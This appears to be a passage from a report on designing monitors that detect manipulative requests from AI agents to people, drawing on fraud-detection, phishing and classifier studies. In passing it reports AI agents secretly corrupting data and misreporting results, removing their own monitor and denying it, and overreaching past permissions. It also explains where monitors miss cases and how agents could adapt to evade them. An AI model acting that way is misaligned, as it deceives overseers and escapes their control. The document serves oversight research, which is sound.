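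Finding the useless rules requires testing them together. A rule that scores poorly by itself may catch a few frauds that every other rule misses, and one that scores well may add nothing because a higher-priority rule already makes the same decisions. Aparício and colleagues therefore replayed past payments through many different combinations of rules and compared the results. A simpler test is enough for a request monitor with five rules. The operator can turn off one rule at a time, replay last month's requests, and see which alerts disappear and whether any of them were worth a reviewer's time.

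## Training a detector to recognise manipulation

A rule can catch only what its writer thought of. A learned detector can find patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, either by learning from labelled examples or, if it is a language model, by applying written instructions to the text. It scores every request, so an operator can set the threshold for review to match the time reviewers have.

Nobody has published a test of a manipulation detector on the requests agents send to people. The best evidence comes from detectors for fraudulent email, manipulation in conversation, and risky actions by programming agents.

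### From a request to a score

A simple learned detector first turns a request into a list of numbers, called features. One feature might be 1 if the message asks for a password and 0 if it doesn't. Another might count how often the agent has written to this person before. Training gives each feature a weight, chosen so that manipulative examples score high and legitimate ones score low. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the detector adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

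score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b sets the score of a request whose features are all zero. Suppose the starting score is one in 50,000 and asking for a password has a weight of 2.3. That weight multiplies the odds by ten, so a request for a password scores about one in 5,000, as it would with a scoring rule.

Training improves on separate rules by setting all the weights together. If an honest agent asks for a password during an outage and says the request is urgent, two separate rules might multiply the odds of manipulation by 100. A detector trained on enough such messages would learn that urgency adds little once the agent has asked for a password, and might multiply the odds by only 12.

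A language model can judge whether a request is manipulative without a list of features. The operator gives it the request, some context and a description of manipulation, and asks for a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100. The model can recognise a threat even when no feature covers its wording.

Both kinds of detector can use the wording of a request, its context and past behaviour as evidence. Suppose an agent writes to an engineer, "The nightly backup failed. Please send me the admin password for the backup server before six." The wording includes a deadline and asks for a password, but so do many honest requests. The context is who asks whom, for what, and at what stage of the job. This request looks much worse if the agent's job is to update the marketing website, or if it finished that job an hour ago. Past behaviour shows what is normal for this agent, or for others doing the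 same work. If none of them has ever contacted this engineer or used the backup server, the request deserves a closer look.

### Detectors of fraudulent email

Email security is the closest tested equivalent. Criminals pose as someone the recipient trusts and ask for a password or a payment, and detectors have to find these messages among millions of honest ones.

*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for emails that lure employees to a fake login page. The researchers tested it on 370 million emails from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covering nearly four years. To protect privacy, the laboratory withheld the text of every message, so the detector had to rely on context and past behaviour.

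Whenever an employee clicked a link in an email, the detector calculated four features. Two measured how often anyone at the laboratory had visited the linked website and how long before the email arrived the first visit was. The other two described the sender and varied with the type of attack. For an outsider using a trusted name, for example, one feature counted the earlier days on which that name and email address had appeared together.

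No single feature would have been enough. Flagging every email in which a regular correspondent appeared to use a new address would have produced more than 1.3 million alerts, because people write from personal accounts and share names. Too few attacks were known to train a detector on examples. Ho and colleagues instead ranked each click by how many other clicks from the past month were no more suspicious on any of the four features. The ranking relied on human judgement only to decide which direction of each feature was suspicious, such as fewer visits to a website.

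Limited to 10 alerts a day, the method caught 17 of 19 attacks. Three standard ways of finding unusual events did far worse with the same features.

| Method | Attacks caught with 10 alerts a day | Daily alerts needed to catch 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' ranking | 17 | 10 |
| Kernel density estimation | 4 | 91 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 4 | 147 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 2,455 |

The standard methods used up their alerts on unusual but harmless events, such as an employee logging in from a distant city where they had often logged in before. A request monitor could make the same mistake by flagging an agent for being unusually cautious.

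The recall of 17 in 19 probably overstates how well the detector works. Only seven of the 19 attacks came from the laboratory's own incident records, and the detector caught six of those. The researchers found the other 12 by investigating alerts from an older version and a batch version of the same detector, so that search would not have found any attack that all the versions missed.

The false-positive rate of 0.004 per cent is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all the laboratory's email, about 263,000 messages on a typical day. The detector scored only emails in which someone had clicked a link, about 1,400 a day, and ten alerts a day are 0.7 per cent of those. An operator comparing two monitors should check that both rates are calculated over the same kind of request.

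The detector raised roughly 500 to 700 alerts for each attack it found, but one analyst could get through a month's alerts in 15 minutes, because the subject line, sender and link were enough to dismiss 98 per cent of them in about two seconds each. If the example company's reviewers could do the same with their 402 daily alerts, and spent ten minutes on each of the rest, they would need about an hour and a half a day instead of 67 hours. They could not expect to work that quickly, because much of what the analysts dismissed was obvious junk, such as a video about stomach problems, while an agent's false alarms would mostly be sensible requests about real work.

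Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019) had far more data and could also read the messages. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* describes their system, BEC-Guard, a product from the security company Barracuda Networks that looks for outsiders posing as a colleague or boss. About 60 per cent of these attacks contain no link, only a plain request, such as one for an urgent bank transfer. Fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack, which is close to the base rate assumed for the example company.

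BEC-Guard works in two stages. The first examines only the header, comparing the sender's name and addresses with those each employee normally uses. If someone seems to be impersonating an employee, the second examines the text or any links.

The first version of the text classifier used a list of suspicious words. Attackers evaded it by slightly changing their wording, and staff had to update the list every day. Cidon and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that learns the phrases from labelled emails. It scores each word or pair of words higher if it is frequent in this email but rare in others, then compares the scores with those of the most similar labelled emails. The strongest phrases included "urgent response" and "got moment", which is what is left of "have you got a moment" after the program removes common words.

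The researchers trained the system on half of a sample of 200 million emails, which contained 4,221 known attacks, and tested it on the other half. Precision was 98.2 per cent and recall 96.9 per cent. For every 1,000 attacks, the header stage passed on all of them and about 7,500 legitimate emails. The second stage then flagged 969 of the attacks and only 18 of the legitimate emails. The header stage alone had a false-positive rate of 0.016 per cent and a precision of 11.7 per cent, which is what the formula for precision gives at this base rate.

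Cidon and colleagues report a combined false-positive rate of one in 5.3 million emails, but the rate calculated from their precision and recall is about one in 2.7 million. The reported rate may be lower because they divided the errors from half the emails by all 200 million. Both rates are at least 10,000 times lower than the example monitor's 0.4 per cent.

The recall is less certain, because the researchers found the attacks with searches based on their assumptions about how attackers behave, and BEC-Guard relies on similar assumptions. At five customers that had reported missed attacks, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks in the month concerned and missed at least five. One attack it missed in the main test was a request for gift-card details, and the training data contained no attacks of that kind.

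An operator of agents could not copy BEC-Guard directly. Barracuda trained it on more than 7,000 labelled attacks from 1,500 organisations, and no operator has nearly that many examples of manipulative requests. The header stage also depends on the sender pretending to be someone else, whereas an agent usually writes from its own account. That stage would have helped with the invented developer in the AISI incident, but not with an agent that lies under its own name.

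Phishing from hijacked accounts is a closer match, since the messages come from a real colleague's address. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) studied 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organisations, and its detector raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails. So a detector can do well even when the sender's address is real. But a phishing email usually has to send its victim to an unfamiliar website, and most requests from agents don't contain such an obvious clue.

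Detectors that rely on past behaviour also need enough of it. The Berkeley detector did as well with three months of history as with six, but with one month it missed one more attack and raised 18 alerts on a typical day instead of 7. An operator that changes models every few weeks may never build up three months of history for any model. The operator could instead compare an agent with others doing the same job, but a habit they all share would then look normal.

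### Scams written by language models

The email detectors predate language models that write convincing messages. A classifier trained on the phrases human criminals favour may miss a model that words every request differently, and Cidon and colleagues already listed uncommon synonyms as a way to evade their classifier. Evidence from context and past behaviour should stay useful for longer, because rewording a message does not change who sent it or what it asks for.

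Newer detectors are often language models themselves. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five of them as defenders in 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stepped in during 231 of the scams and one legitimate conversation. GPT-4o stepped in during 12 legitimate conversations and Llama 3.1-8B during 19, while Qwen2.5-7B did not react to any of the scams. The choice of model made a large difference in this test, but in BEC-Guard, five different algorithms for the text classifier all had a precision between 96 and 99 per cent.

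One mistake in 60 is encouraging, but 60 cases are too few to judge a monitor for rare events. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 9 per cent, which would mean between 40 and 9,000 false alerts a day at the example company.

Models seem to detect manipulation less often when they are taking part in the conversation. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), models played the victim in simulated dialogues, and in one set of results they detected the scam in 9 to 51 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 did best, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did worst. The models and scams differed from those in *Beyond Detection*, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they are a reason to use a separate monitor rather than ask a helpful assistant to watch for manipulation while it does something else.

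A specialised detector need not be large. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) turned 571 Korean phone-scam cases into 22,712 training examples. A model trained on them outperformed GPT-4o by 13 per cent with 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A few hundred well-documented cases may therefore be enough to train a useful detector that is small enough to run on every request, provided that new manipulative agents resemble earlier ones.

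### Manipulation in ordinary conversation

Much everyday manipulation lacks the recognisable plot of a scam, and language models are much worse at telling it from ordinary talk. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several models on dialogues from films, web videos and courtrooms, and also trained small models for the task. The table gives recall and then the false-positive rate, calculated from their published precision, recall and counts.

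| Dialogues | GPT-5 Chat | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Phi-3.5-mini after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 96% / 80% | 92% / 64% | 86% / 44% |
| Web videos | 94% / 85% | 71% / 57% | 83% / 23% |
| Courtrooms | 46% / 5% | 40% / 1% | 80% / 4% |

On the film dialogues, GPT-5 Chat flagged four out of five harmless conversations. Its accuracy was 72.6 per cent, but about 69 per cent of the test dialogues were manipulative, so a program that labelled every dialogue manipulative would have done nearly as well. On the courtroom dialogues it missed more than half the manipulation, perhaps because it treated pressure from a lawyer as normal. The same model with the same instructions can therefore flag far too much in one setting and far too little in another, so operators have to test it on their own agents' requests.

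Training helped, especially in reducing false alarms, but a false-positive rate of 4 per cent would still mean 4,000 false alerts a day at the example company. Gao and colleagues report only the models' yes-or-no answers, so their results don't show how much manipulation the models would catch at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

GPT-5 Chat is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better, though the labels may limit the improvement. Three people labelled each of the web-video dialogues, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.52. The test used only the dialogues on which all three agreed, so it left out the most doubtful cases. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by 13 models, also acknowledges that judging covert strategies involves subjective interpretation. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that experts and laypeople disagreed about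 borderline replies.

Longer instructions don't reliably help. When Gao and colleagues asked one small model to reason step by step, its recall on the film dialogues dropped from 62 to 15 per cent. The same request barely affected another small model. Operators should rerun their tests after any change to a monitor's instructions, even one that looks harmless.

Models can easily explain why a dialogue is manipulative, since they can point to a threat or a guilt trip, but they are worse at explaining why one is not. Gao and colleagues therefore had a large model write wrong explanations and then criticise them, and trained the small models on the criticisms. When they left this step out, the small model they checked flagged more harmless dialogues. Training data for a request monitor should also include honest requests that look suspicious, with reasons why they are acceptable.

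Some lies are impossible to detect from the conversation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two models that gave the same denial, one truthfully and one falsely, and could tell them apart only by examining the models' internal activity.

### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, which checks Claude Code's actions before they run, is the best-documented detector already used alongside agents. It doesn't check what Claude Code tells people, but much of its design could also be used in a monitor for agents' requests to humans.

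Fixed rules first allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can easily reverse. A language model checks everything else by reading the user's messages and the agent's commands. In the first stage, it answers with a single word and is told to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, a second stage has it reason carefully about the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slow reasoning is seldom necessary.

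Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | Invented data thefts missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode's second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but let through about 11 per cent of the real overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. BEC-Guard's second stage did much better, removing 99.8 per cent of the false alarms and losing only 3 per cent of the attacks. The tasks are very different, but one likely reason is that BEC-Guard's second stage uses new evidence, while auto mode's rereads the same evidence. A request monitor could follow BEC-Guard by checking the context and then the wording, or the message and then the agent's log.

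The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. The true figure could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic also drew the cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who wrote "clean up the PR", for example, had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. A request monitor would face the same problem whenever an agent tells someone that a colleague has already approved something. It would have to find the approval and work out what it covered.

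Anthropic's choice of what the classifier reads carries over less well to monitoring requests. When Anthropic included the agent's own messages and the results from its tools, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. When it included only the commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A request monitor has to read the agent's messages, so it would probably lose some accuracy too. Splitting the job between two models could limit that loss. One would list the factual claims in a request, and the other would check them against the log and the user's instructions without reading the agent's arguments. Nobody has tested this on agents' requests.

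The 0.4 per cent figure may not hold for a manipulation detector. Deciding whether a plea for help is fair takes judgement, whereas a command's deletion of a shared database is usually a matter of fact. False alarms are also less disruptive in auto mode, because the agent normally tries another approach and nobody has to review anything.

Still, the figures show what a similar design might achieve. Suppose that rules let through 90,000 of the example company's 100,000 daily requests, that the other 10,000 include both manipulative ones, and that auto mode's error rates apply to them. The first stage would raise about 850 false alerts, far more than the 180 alerts the reviewers can handle. The two stages together would raise only about 40, and would catch an average of 1.7 of the two manipulative requests. The reviewers would then have time to spare, so the operator could set the second stage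 to flag more requests and catch some of the manipulative ones it would otherwise miss.

### Dividing the work between rules and models

Few studies have compared rules and trained models on the same data. Banks have been slow to give up their rules. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a review of anti-money-laundering technology, cites earlier research which found that replacing rules with machine learning was still more an aspiration than a reality.

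Partial comparisons in the email studies favour a mixture of learned models and hand-written rules. Barracuda's learned text classifier replaced a keyword list that had become too much work to maintain, though Cidon and colleagues give no figures for the old version. They also kept a list, partly compiled by hand, of web services such as LinkedIn that legitimately send email in employees' names. At Berkeley, Ho and colleagues dropped their hand-chosen fixed thresholds, but their ranking worked because people had specified which direction was suspicious for each feature. Auto mode mixes the two even more closely, because besides its fixed rules it has more than twenty blocking rules that Anthropic wrote in plain language for the model to interpret.

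Banks use both rules and trained models because a rule can be ready on the day a new fraud appears, while a model can weigh dozens of signs that are each too weak to serve as a rule. Each also catches some fraud that the other misses. One of the merchants Aparício and colleagues studied still needed some of its optional rules alongside a trained model.

In a request monitor, rules should let routine requests through and check facts that a program can look up, such as the age of an account. They should also send every request to switch off a safeguard straight to a reviewer, so that the reviewer sees it even if the model gives it a low score.

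The model should do the work that requires reading. It can identify the claims in a message so that a rule can check them, recognise pressure that is worded in unfamiliar ways, and judge whether a request makes sense for the agent's job. It should also receive the rules' results as features. It can then combine everything into a single score, taking into account that some rules often match the same honest requests. The operator can use that score to choose which requests get the 180 reviews.

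An operator starting today would have to use a language model with written instructions, because it has no labelled requests to train a detector on. Each alert a reviewer settles can become a labelled example, so the operator should store the request, its context and the verdict from the first day.

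## Collecting labels and keeping up with change

Reviewers' verdicts cover only the requests that the monitor flagged, so a detector trained only on those verdicts learns nothing about the manipulation that the monitor missed. Banks have the same problem, but they also hear from customers who find a strange payment on their statements. Agent operators need a substitute for those complaints.

### Where fraud labels come from

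A label is a recorded judgement that a past payment was fraudulent or genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe three sources of labels. Investigators give verdicts on the day's alerts. Customers dispute payments they don't recognise, often weeks later, because some people rarely read their statements and the paperwork takes time. The bank presumes every other payment was genuine once enough days have passed without a dispute. Most labels come from this presumption, and some are wrong because nobody noticed the fraud.

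Label delay is the time between a payment and its label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies often wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model, and that insurers can wait years. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delay only makes performance estimates out of date if neither the model's decisions nor the true answers affect which labels arrive.

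Selection bias arises when a detector's decisions affect which payments get labelled. Investigators check only the payments that the detector flags, so the newest labels all come from payments that already looked suspicious. Blocked payments add to the bias because nobody checks them. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that if a bank records them all as fraud, its next model will learn to repeat the last one's mistakes.

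Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated how this bias affects learning. Each insurance claim had two features, and the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. It kept picking claims that scored the maximum on both features, so it could learn their combined effect but not how much each one mattered. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates had settled on the wrong values. When it instead picked claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be picked, its estimates settled on the right values. A request monitor could make the same mistake if reviewers saw only urgent requests for passwords, because it could not learn whether the urgency or the password was the warning sign.

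### Training two models instead of one

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues address the problem by training two models every day. In their main tests, the first learned only from investigators' verdicts over the previous 15 days. The second learned from all payments made on the eight oldest of those days, whose labels had arrived after an assumed delay of a week. The system averaged the two models' probabilities for each new payment and sent the highest-scoring cases to investigators.

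If one model were trained on all the labels instead, a few thousand verdicts would have little influence among more than a million delayed labels. The two sets also contain different information, since verdicts help a model distinguish fraud from honest payments that look like fraud, and delayed labels help it distinguish fraud from ordinary shopping.

The researchers tested the method on more than 75 million online card payments from a three-year period, about 0.2 per cent of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Training the models separately produced more precise alerts than pooling the data. Even the model trained only on investigators' verdicts produced more precise alerts than the pooled model, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments from most to least suspicious, because most payments look nothing like the ones that trigger alerts.

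Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how the method coped with sudden change by joining payments from pairs of non-consecutive months into ten short streams. After the join, precision fell by 7.7 per cent of its earlier value for the combined system and by 12.5 per cent for a model trained only on delayed labels. This shows that recent verdicts help a system adapt. It does not show that keeping them separate helps, because the researchers did not report this test for the pooled model.

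They also tried the standard correction for selection bias, which gives each training example a weight:

weight = average chance of being checked / this payment's chance of being checked

The correction gives more weight to under-represented payments. Suppose investigators check one payment in 1,000. A payment with a 50 per cent chance of being checked gets a weight of 0.002, while one with a 0.05 per cent chance gets a weight of 2. But the payments most likely to be checked are also most likely to be fraud, so the correction gave the least weight to the cases the model most needed to recognise, and precision fell. The same correction worked when the researchers drew the training payments at random from those above €500, because the chance of selection then depended on the amount and not on whether the payment was fraudulent.

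Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found a simpler remedy that did help. They used 12 million card payments over 60 days, again with 100 checks a day. Each day they picked 1,000 unchecked payments at random, labelled them all genuine, and added them to the training data. The precision of the top 100 alerts rose by 5.84 per cent. With fraud at about 0.2 per cent, roughly two of the 1,000 labels would have been wrong each day. If an operator labelled 1,000 agents' requests a day in the same way, with a base rate of one in 50,000, it would make one such mistake every 50 days.

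An operator can therefore treat unflagged requests as honest when it needs training examples, but not when it is estimating how much manipulation the monitor misses, because that would count every miss as honest.

### Why silence proves little

A cardholder can spot missing money by checking a statement, but an engineer who approved an update because an agent falsely said the tests had passed may see nothing wrong for months, then blame an ordinary bug. Waiting 120 days for a complaint would not help if the engineer never learns of the lie.

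Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how often people notice when an AI agent manipulates them. Their 233 participants discussed invented financial or emotional decisions with an agent that was either neutral or secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with the manipulative agents and 13 per cent with the neutral one. Between 76 and 86 per cent of participants who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful, and fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though up to 29 per cent did in the financial scenarios. The researchers never asked directly about hidden motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't report, and an operator that waits for complaints would not hear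 about those either.

Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that in real conversations, most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's help kept expressing them and showed no regret.

Approval is no more reliable as a label. Simon Willison, a software developer, blogged about a study in which Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. An operator that recorded every approved request as legitimate would have mislabelled the dangerous commands that the other 86 per cent approved.

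### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers examine requests whether or not the monitor flagged them. This can uncover kinds of manipulation that neither the monitor nor its designers anticipated. But at a base rate of one in 50,000, the chance that an audit of 1,000 requests includes at least one manipulative request is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 2%

The audit would take the example company's five reviewers more than five working days, and they could not examine alerts during that time. If they sampled only requests that the monitor had not flagged, the chance of finding any manipulative requests would fall to about 0.2 per cent, because only about one in 450,000 of those requests is manipulative.

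If an audit of 1,000 requests found no manipulation, the operator could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all requests were manipulative. That would still allow almost 300 manipulative requests a day.

Audits are more useful where fraud is common. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated a system that approves payments automatically only when random audits of similar payments have found little enough fraud, and sends the rest to people. On one set of online payments, with labels arriving after three days, people had the least work when the system audited 10 per cent of payments. They reviewed 23 per cent of payments in total, including the audits. Auditing 5 per cent raised that total to 27 per cent, because it produced too little evidence to automate as much. Auditing 30 per cent raised it to 38 per cent, because the audits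 themselves took so much time. Even a small audit found plenty of fraud in this set, since 3.7 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, about 1,800 times the base rate in the example.

Checking random cases also has drawbacks. When Carcillo and colleagues used five of the 100 daily checks on random payments, precision fell. This is unsurprising, since 300 random checks over 60 days would find less than one fraud on average. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine.

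The results seem compatible with Revelas and colleagues' simulation, in which random selection made learning possible, because their method still favoured suspicious claims and they measured what the insurer eventually learned, not how much fraud it caught each day. An operator can take a similar approach by auditing some kinds of requests more often, such as those just below the threshold or those addressed to strangers. It should record each request's chance of selection, so that a missed case drawn with a one in ten chance counts as ten in the estimated total of missed cases. Every request needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out whole categories. Since audits will yield few examples to train on, their main purpose should be to measure what the monitor misses. A manager will probably have to set aside time for them.

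An audit also depends on a complete list of requests. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

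### Planted requests

An operator can also write manipulative requests itself and mix them in with the real ones. It knows the correct labels for these requests immediately and with certainty. The planted requests also test the reviewers, who may get careless after days of false alarms. Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted request of this kind. According to Willison, auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the harmful actions.

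Planted requests contain only the tricks their writers thought of, so a monitor that catches 89 of 100 planted bribes and threats may still miss most slow persuasion. A detector trained on planted requests may also learn to recognise the writers' style instead of manipulation. Having several people and models write the requests, and keeping some writers' work out of the training data, would help reveal this.

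Operators should also keep planted requests out of their statistics, because ten a day would outnumber the real manipulative requests five to one. If someone approves a planted request, the system must make sure that the approval has no effect, since an employee who really handed over a password would have been harmed by the test.

### Checking the agent's reasons afterwards

Even when nobody complains, the operator can check a week later whether an agent's claims were true, such as that a backup had failed, that a customer was waiting or that the security team had agreed. By then there may be an outage report or a message from the customer that did not exist when the monitor first read the request. A program can check some of these claims, so the operator can cover far more requests than reviewers could read.

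Like checks against the agent's log, these checks miss guilt trips, threats and most omissions, and they don't show whether a false reason was a lie or a mistake. The label should therefore record that the reason was false, and a reviewer should decide whether the request was manipulative.

Asking the agent directly takes little effort and sometimes works. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced some of its data with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly what it had done. But the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor denied this to its programmer, so a denial is not good evidence that a request was honest.

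### Labels from two people

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when manipulation is rare, even a few mistakes can make the labels unreliable. Suppose reviewers examine 180 alerts a day, two of which are for manipulative requests, and wrongly label 1 per cent of the honest requests as manipulative. That adds about 1.8 false labels a day, so nearly half the requests labelled manipulative in the training data would be honest.

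A second reviewer could independently check the three or four requests a day that the first labels manipulative. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly label the same request manipulative only about once every eight weeks. This check would take about 40 minutes a day, while having two people label all 180 alerts would double the work. It would miss manipulative requests that the first reviewer cleared, so the second should also check a sample of those cleared.

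The two reviewers will often make the same mistake, because they see the same evidence and a convincing lie may fool both. They will also disagree about borderline cases, as the experts and laypeople in Akbulut and colleagues' study did. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and the operator should label requests they disagree on as "disputed" instead of forcing a decision. Disputed requests make poor training examples, but if their number suddenly grows, the written definition of manipulation may need revising.

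### How ordinary changes affect a monitor

Even correct labels go out of date. Drift is change over time in what legitimate or manipulative requests look like, and much of it happens without anyone trying to evade the monitor. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of holidays, when people buy more and different things. They also found that a model trained on the latest week of payments, as if all the labels were already known, did better than one trained on older payments. This suggests that even a week's delay matters.

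Agents' requests may change faster than shopping habits, because an operator can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. Suppose the new model begins every request by explaining what will go wrong if nobody answers. The old monitor might wrongly flag this as pressure, and its false-positive rate might double from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, giving the example company 800 false alerts a day. If reviewers still examined only the top 180, honest requests in the new style could push manipulative ones off the list. If the new model instead sounded more relaxed, its manipulative requests could score too low to reach a reviewer.

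A new tool or setting can also change which requests people receive. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, most users stopped seeing routine permission prompts, but Claude may still ask them for approval when the classifier model blocks an action. The routine prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A monitor trained on the earlier prompts would have learned mainly from harmless requests, but would then receive many about actions the classifier had just blocked.

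When a monitor flags more cases, it can be hard to tell what has changed. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of potential harm to users' judgement became more common during 2025, particularly after May. The rise coincided with new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier topics could not explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. An operator that sees more alerts should likewise check whether its monitor has changed before concluding that its agents have become more manipulative. It can run the current monitor on a fixed set of old requests. If the monitor flags as many of those as before, the change is in the new requests or in who sends them.

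An operator can detect some drift without labels by tracking how long requests are, how often they mention a deadline, and what share the monitor flags for each model and tool. But *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites research showing that such methods can detect only changes in the inputs, not changes in what the same inputs mean. For example, if a company stopped approving software updates in advance, an agent's claim that "the security team has already approved this" would go from true to false without any change in wording.

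The monitor's own confidence cannot replace new labels. One common method estimates a model's accuracy from the probabilities it assigns. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these probabilities become unreliable when the meaning of the inputs changes, and that the method then usually overestimates performance. Deng proves that no number of past audits can guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. In simulations where the true risk had risen above the permitted limit, a system that assumed no change still approved automation in up to 99.96 per cent of runs, compared with at most about 4 per cent when it allowed for the full change.

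Before a planned switch to a new model, an operator can run the new model on copies of recent jobs, have reviewers label a sample of its requests, and adjust the monitor's threshold. The operator should also save some audits and planted requests for the first days after the switch, when the old labels are least reliable.

To keep up with gradual change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrain their models every day on recent payments and drop the older ones. A request monitor could treat examples of honest requests this way, since thousands of new ones arrive every day, but examples of manipulative requests are too scarce to discard after two weeks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention methods that keep the rare cases while replacing the common ones. An operator could do the same, removing an old example of a manipulative request only when the tool or procedure it depended on no longer exists.

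## When agents adapt to the monitor

Retraining helps a monitor keep up with changes that would have happened anyway, but it helps less when the monitor itself causes the change. When a bank blocks one kind of payment, criminals look for another. Agents' requests could likewise shift towards whatever the monitor lets through.

### A game between a filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this adaptation as a game between a detector's owner and an opponent. The opponent can alter a bad message so that the detector passes it, but loses something with each change, so altering the message is worthwhile only if the total loss is less than the value of getting it through. The owner then adjusts what the detector blocks to allow for those changes.

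Suppose a spam filter blocks every email that scores above zero. Getting an email through is worth $20 to the spammer. Each harmless word the spammer adds costs $1 and lowers the score by 2. An email that scores 9 needs five extra words, so the spammer pays $5 to gain $20. An email that scores 60 would need 30 words, which would cost $30, so the spammer gives up on it.

To respond, the filter has to estimate which emails are likely to be disguises. Suppose five honest emails and one spam email a day normally have a certain form, so the filter passes them all. If that form is also the cheapest disguise for 60 other spam emails, 61 of the 66 that now arrive in that form are spam, and the filter should probably block them. In general, the chance that a spam email arrives as x′ is the sum of the chances of all the original emails x that the spammer would turn into x′:

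P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam, before changes)

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The table shows how many spam emails got through.

| What the spammer could do | Before any changes | After the changes | Once the filter anticipated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add words at a fixed cost | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add words at a cost per letter | 94 | 477 | 94 |
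| Replace words with synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter became useless when the spammer could add words. Adjusting it to anticipate those changes restored it completely, without blocking more honest emails than before. But the filter was given exact information about which changes the spammer could make, what they cost and what a delivered email was worth, while an operator would have to guess all of this for its agents.

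When the researchers let both sides keep playing and spammers could add words, the game never settled. The added words began to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to them. An operator should therefore be careful about deleting a rule just because nothing has matched it for months.

### Public rules and checks

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a detector whose owner moves first and publishes the rule. In its example, a school has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can buy more.

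Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $1,000 to a family, and a book costs $10. Families will buy up to about 100 books to get a place, so a requirement of 100 would admit nearly everyone. A requirement of 200 would admit only families that already had at least about 100, but many of them would have to buy up to 100 books they don't need. A monitor that demands more evidence from agents because some might fake it would likewise make extra work for the honest ones.

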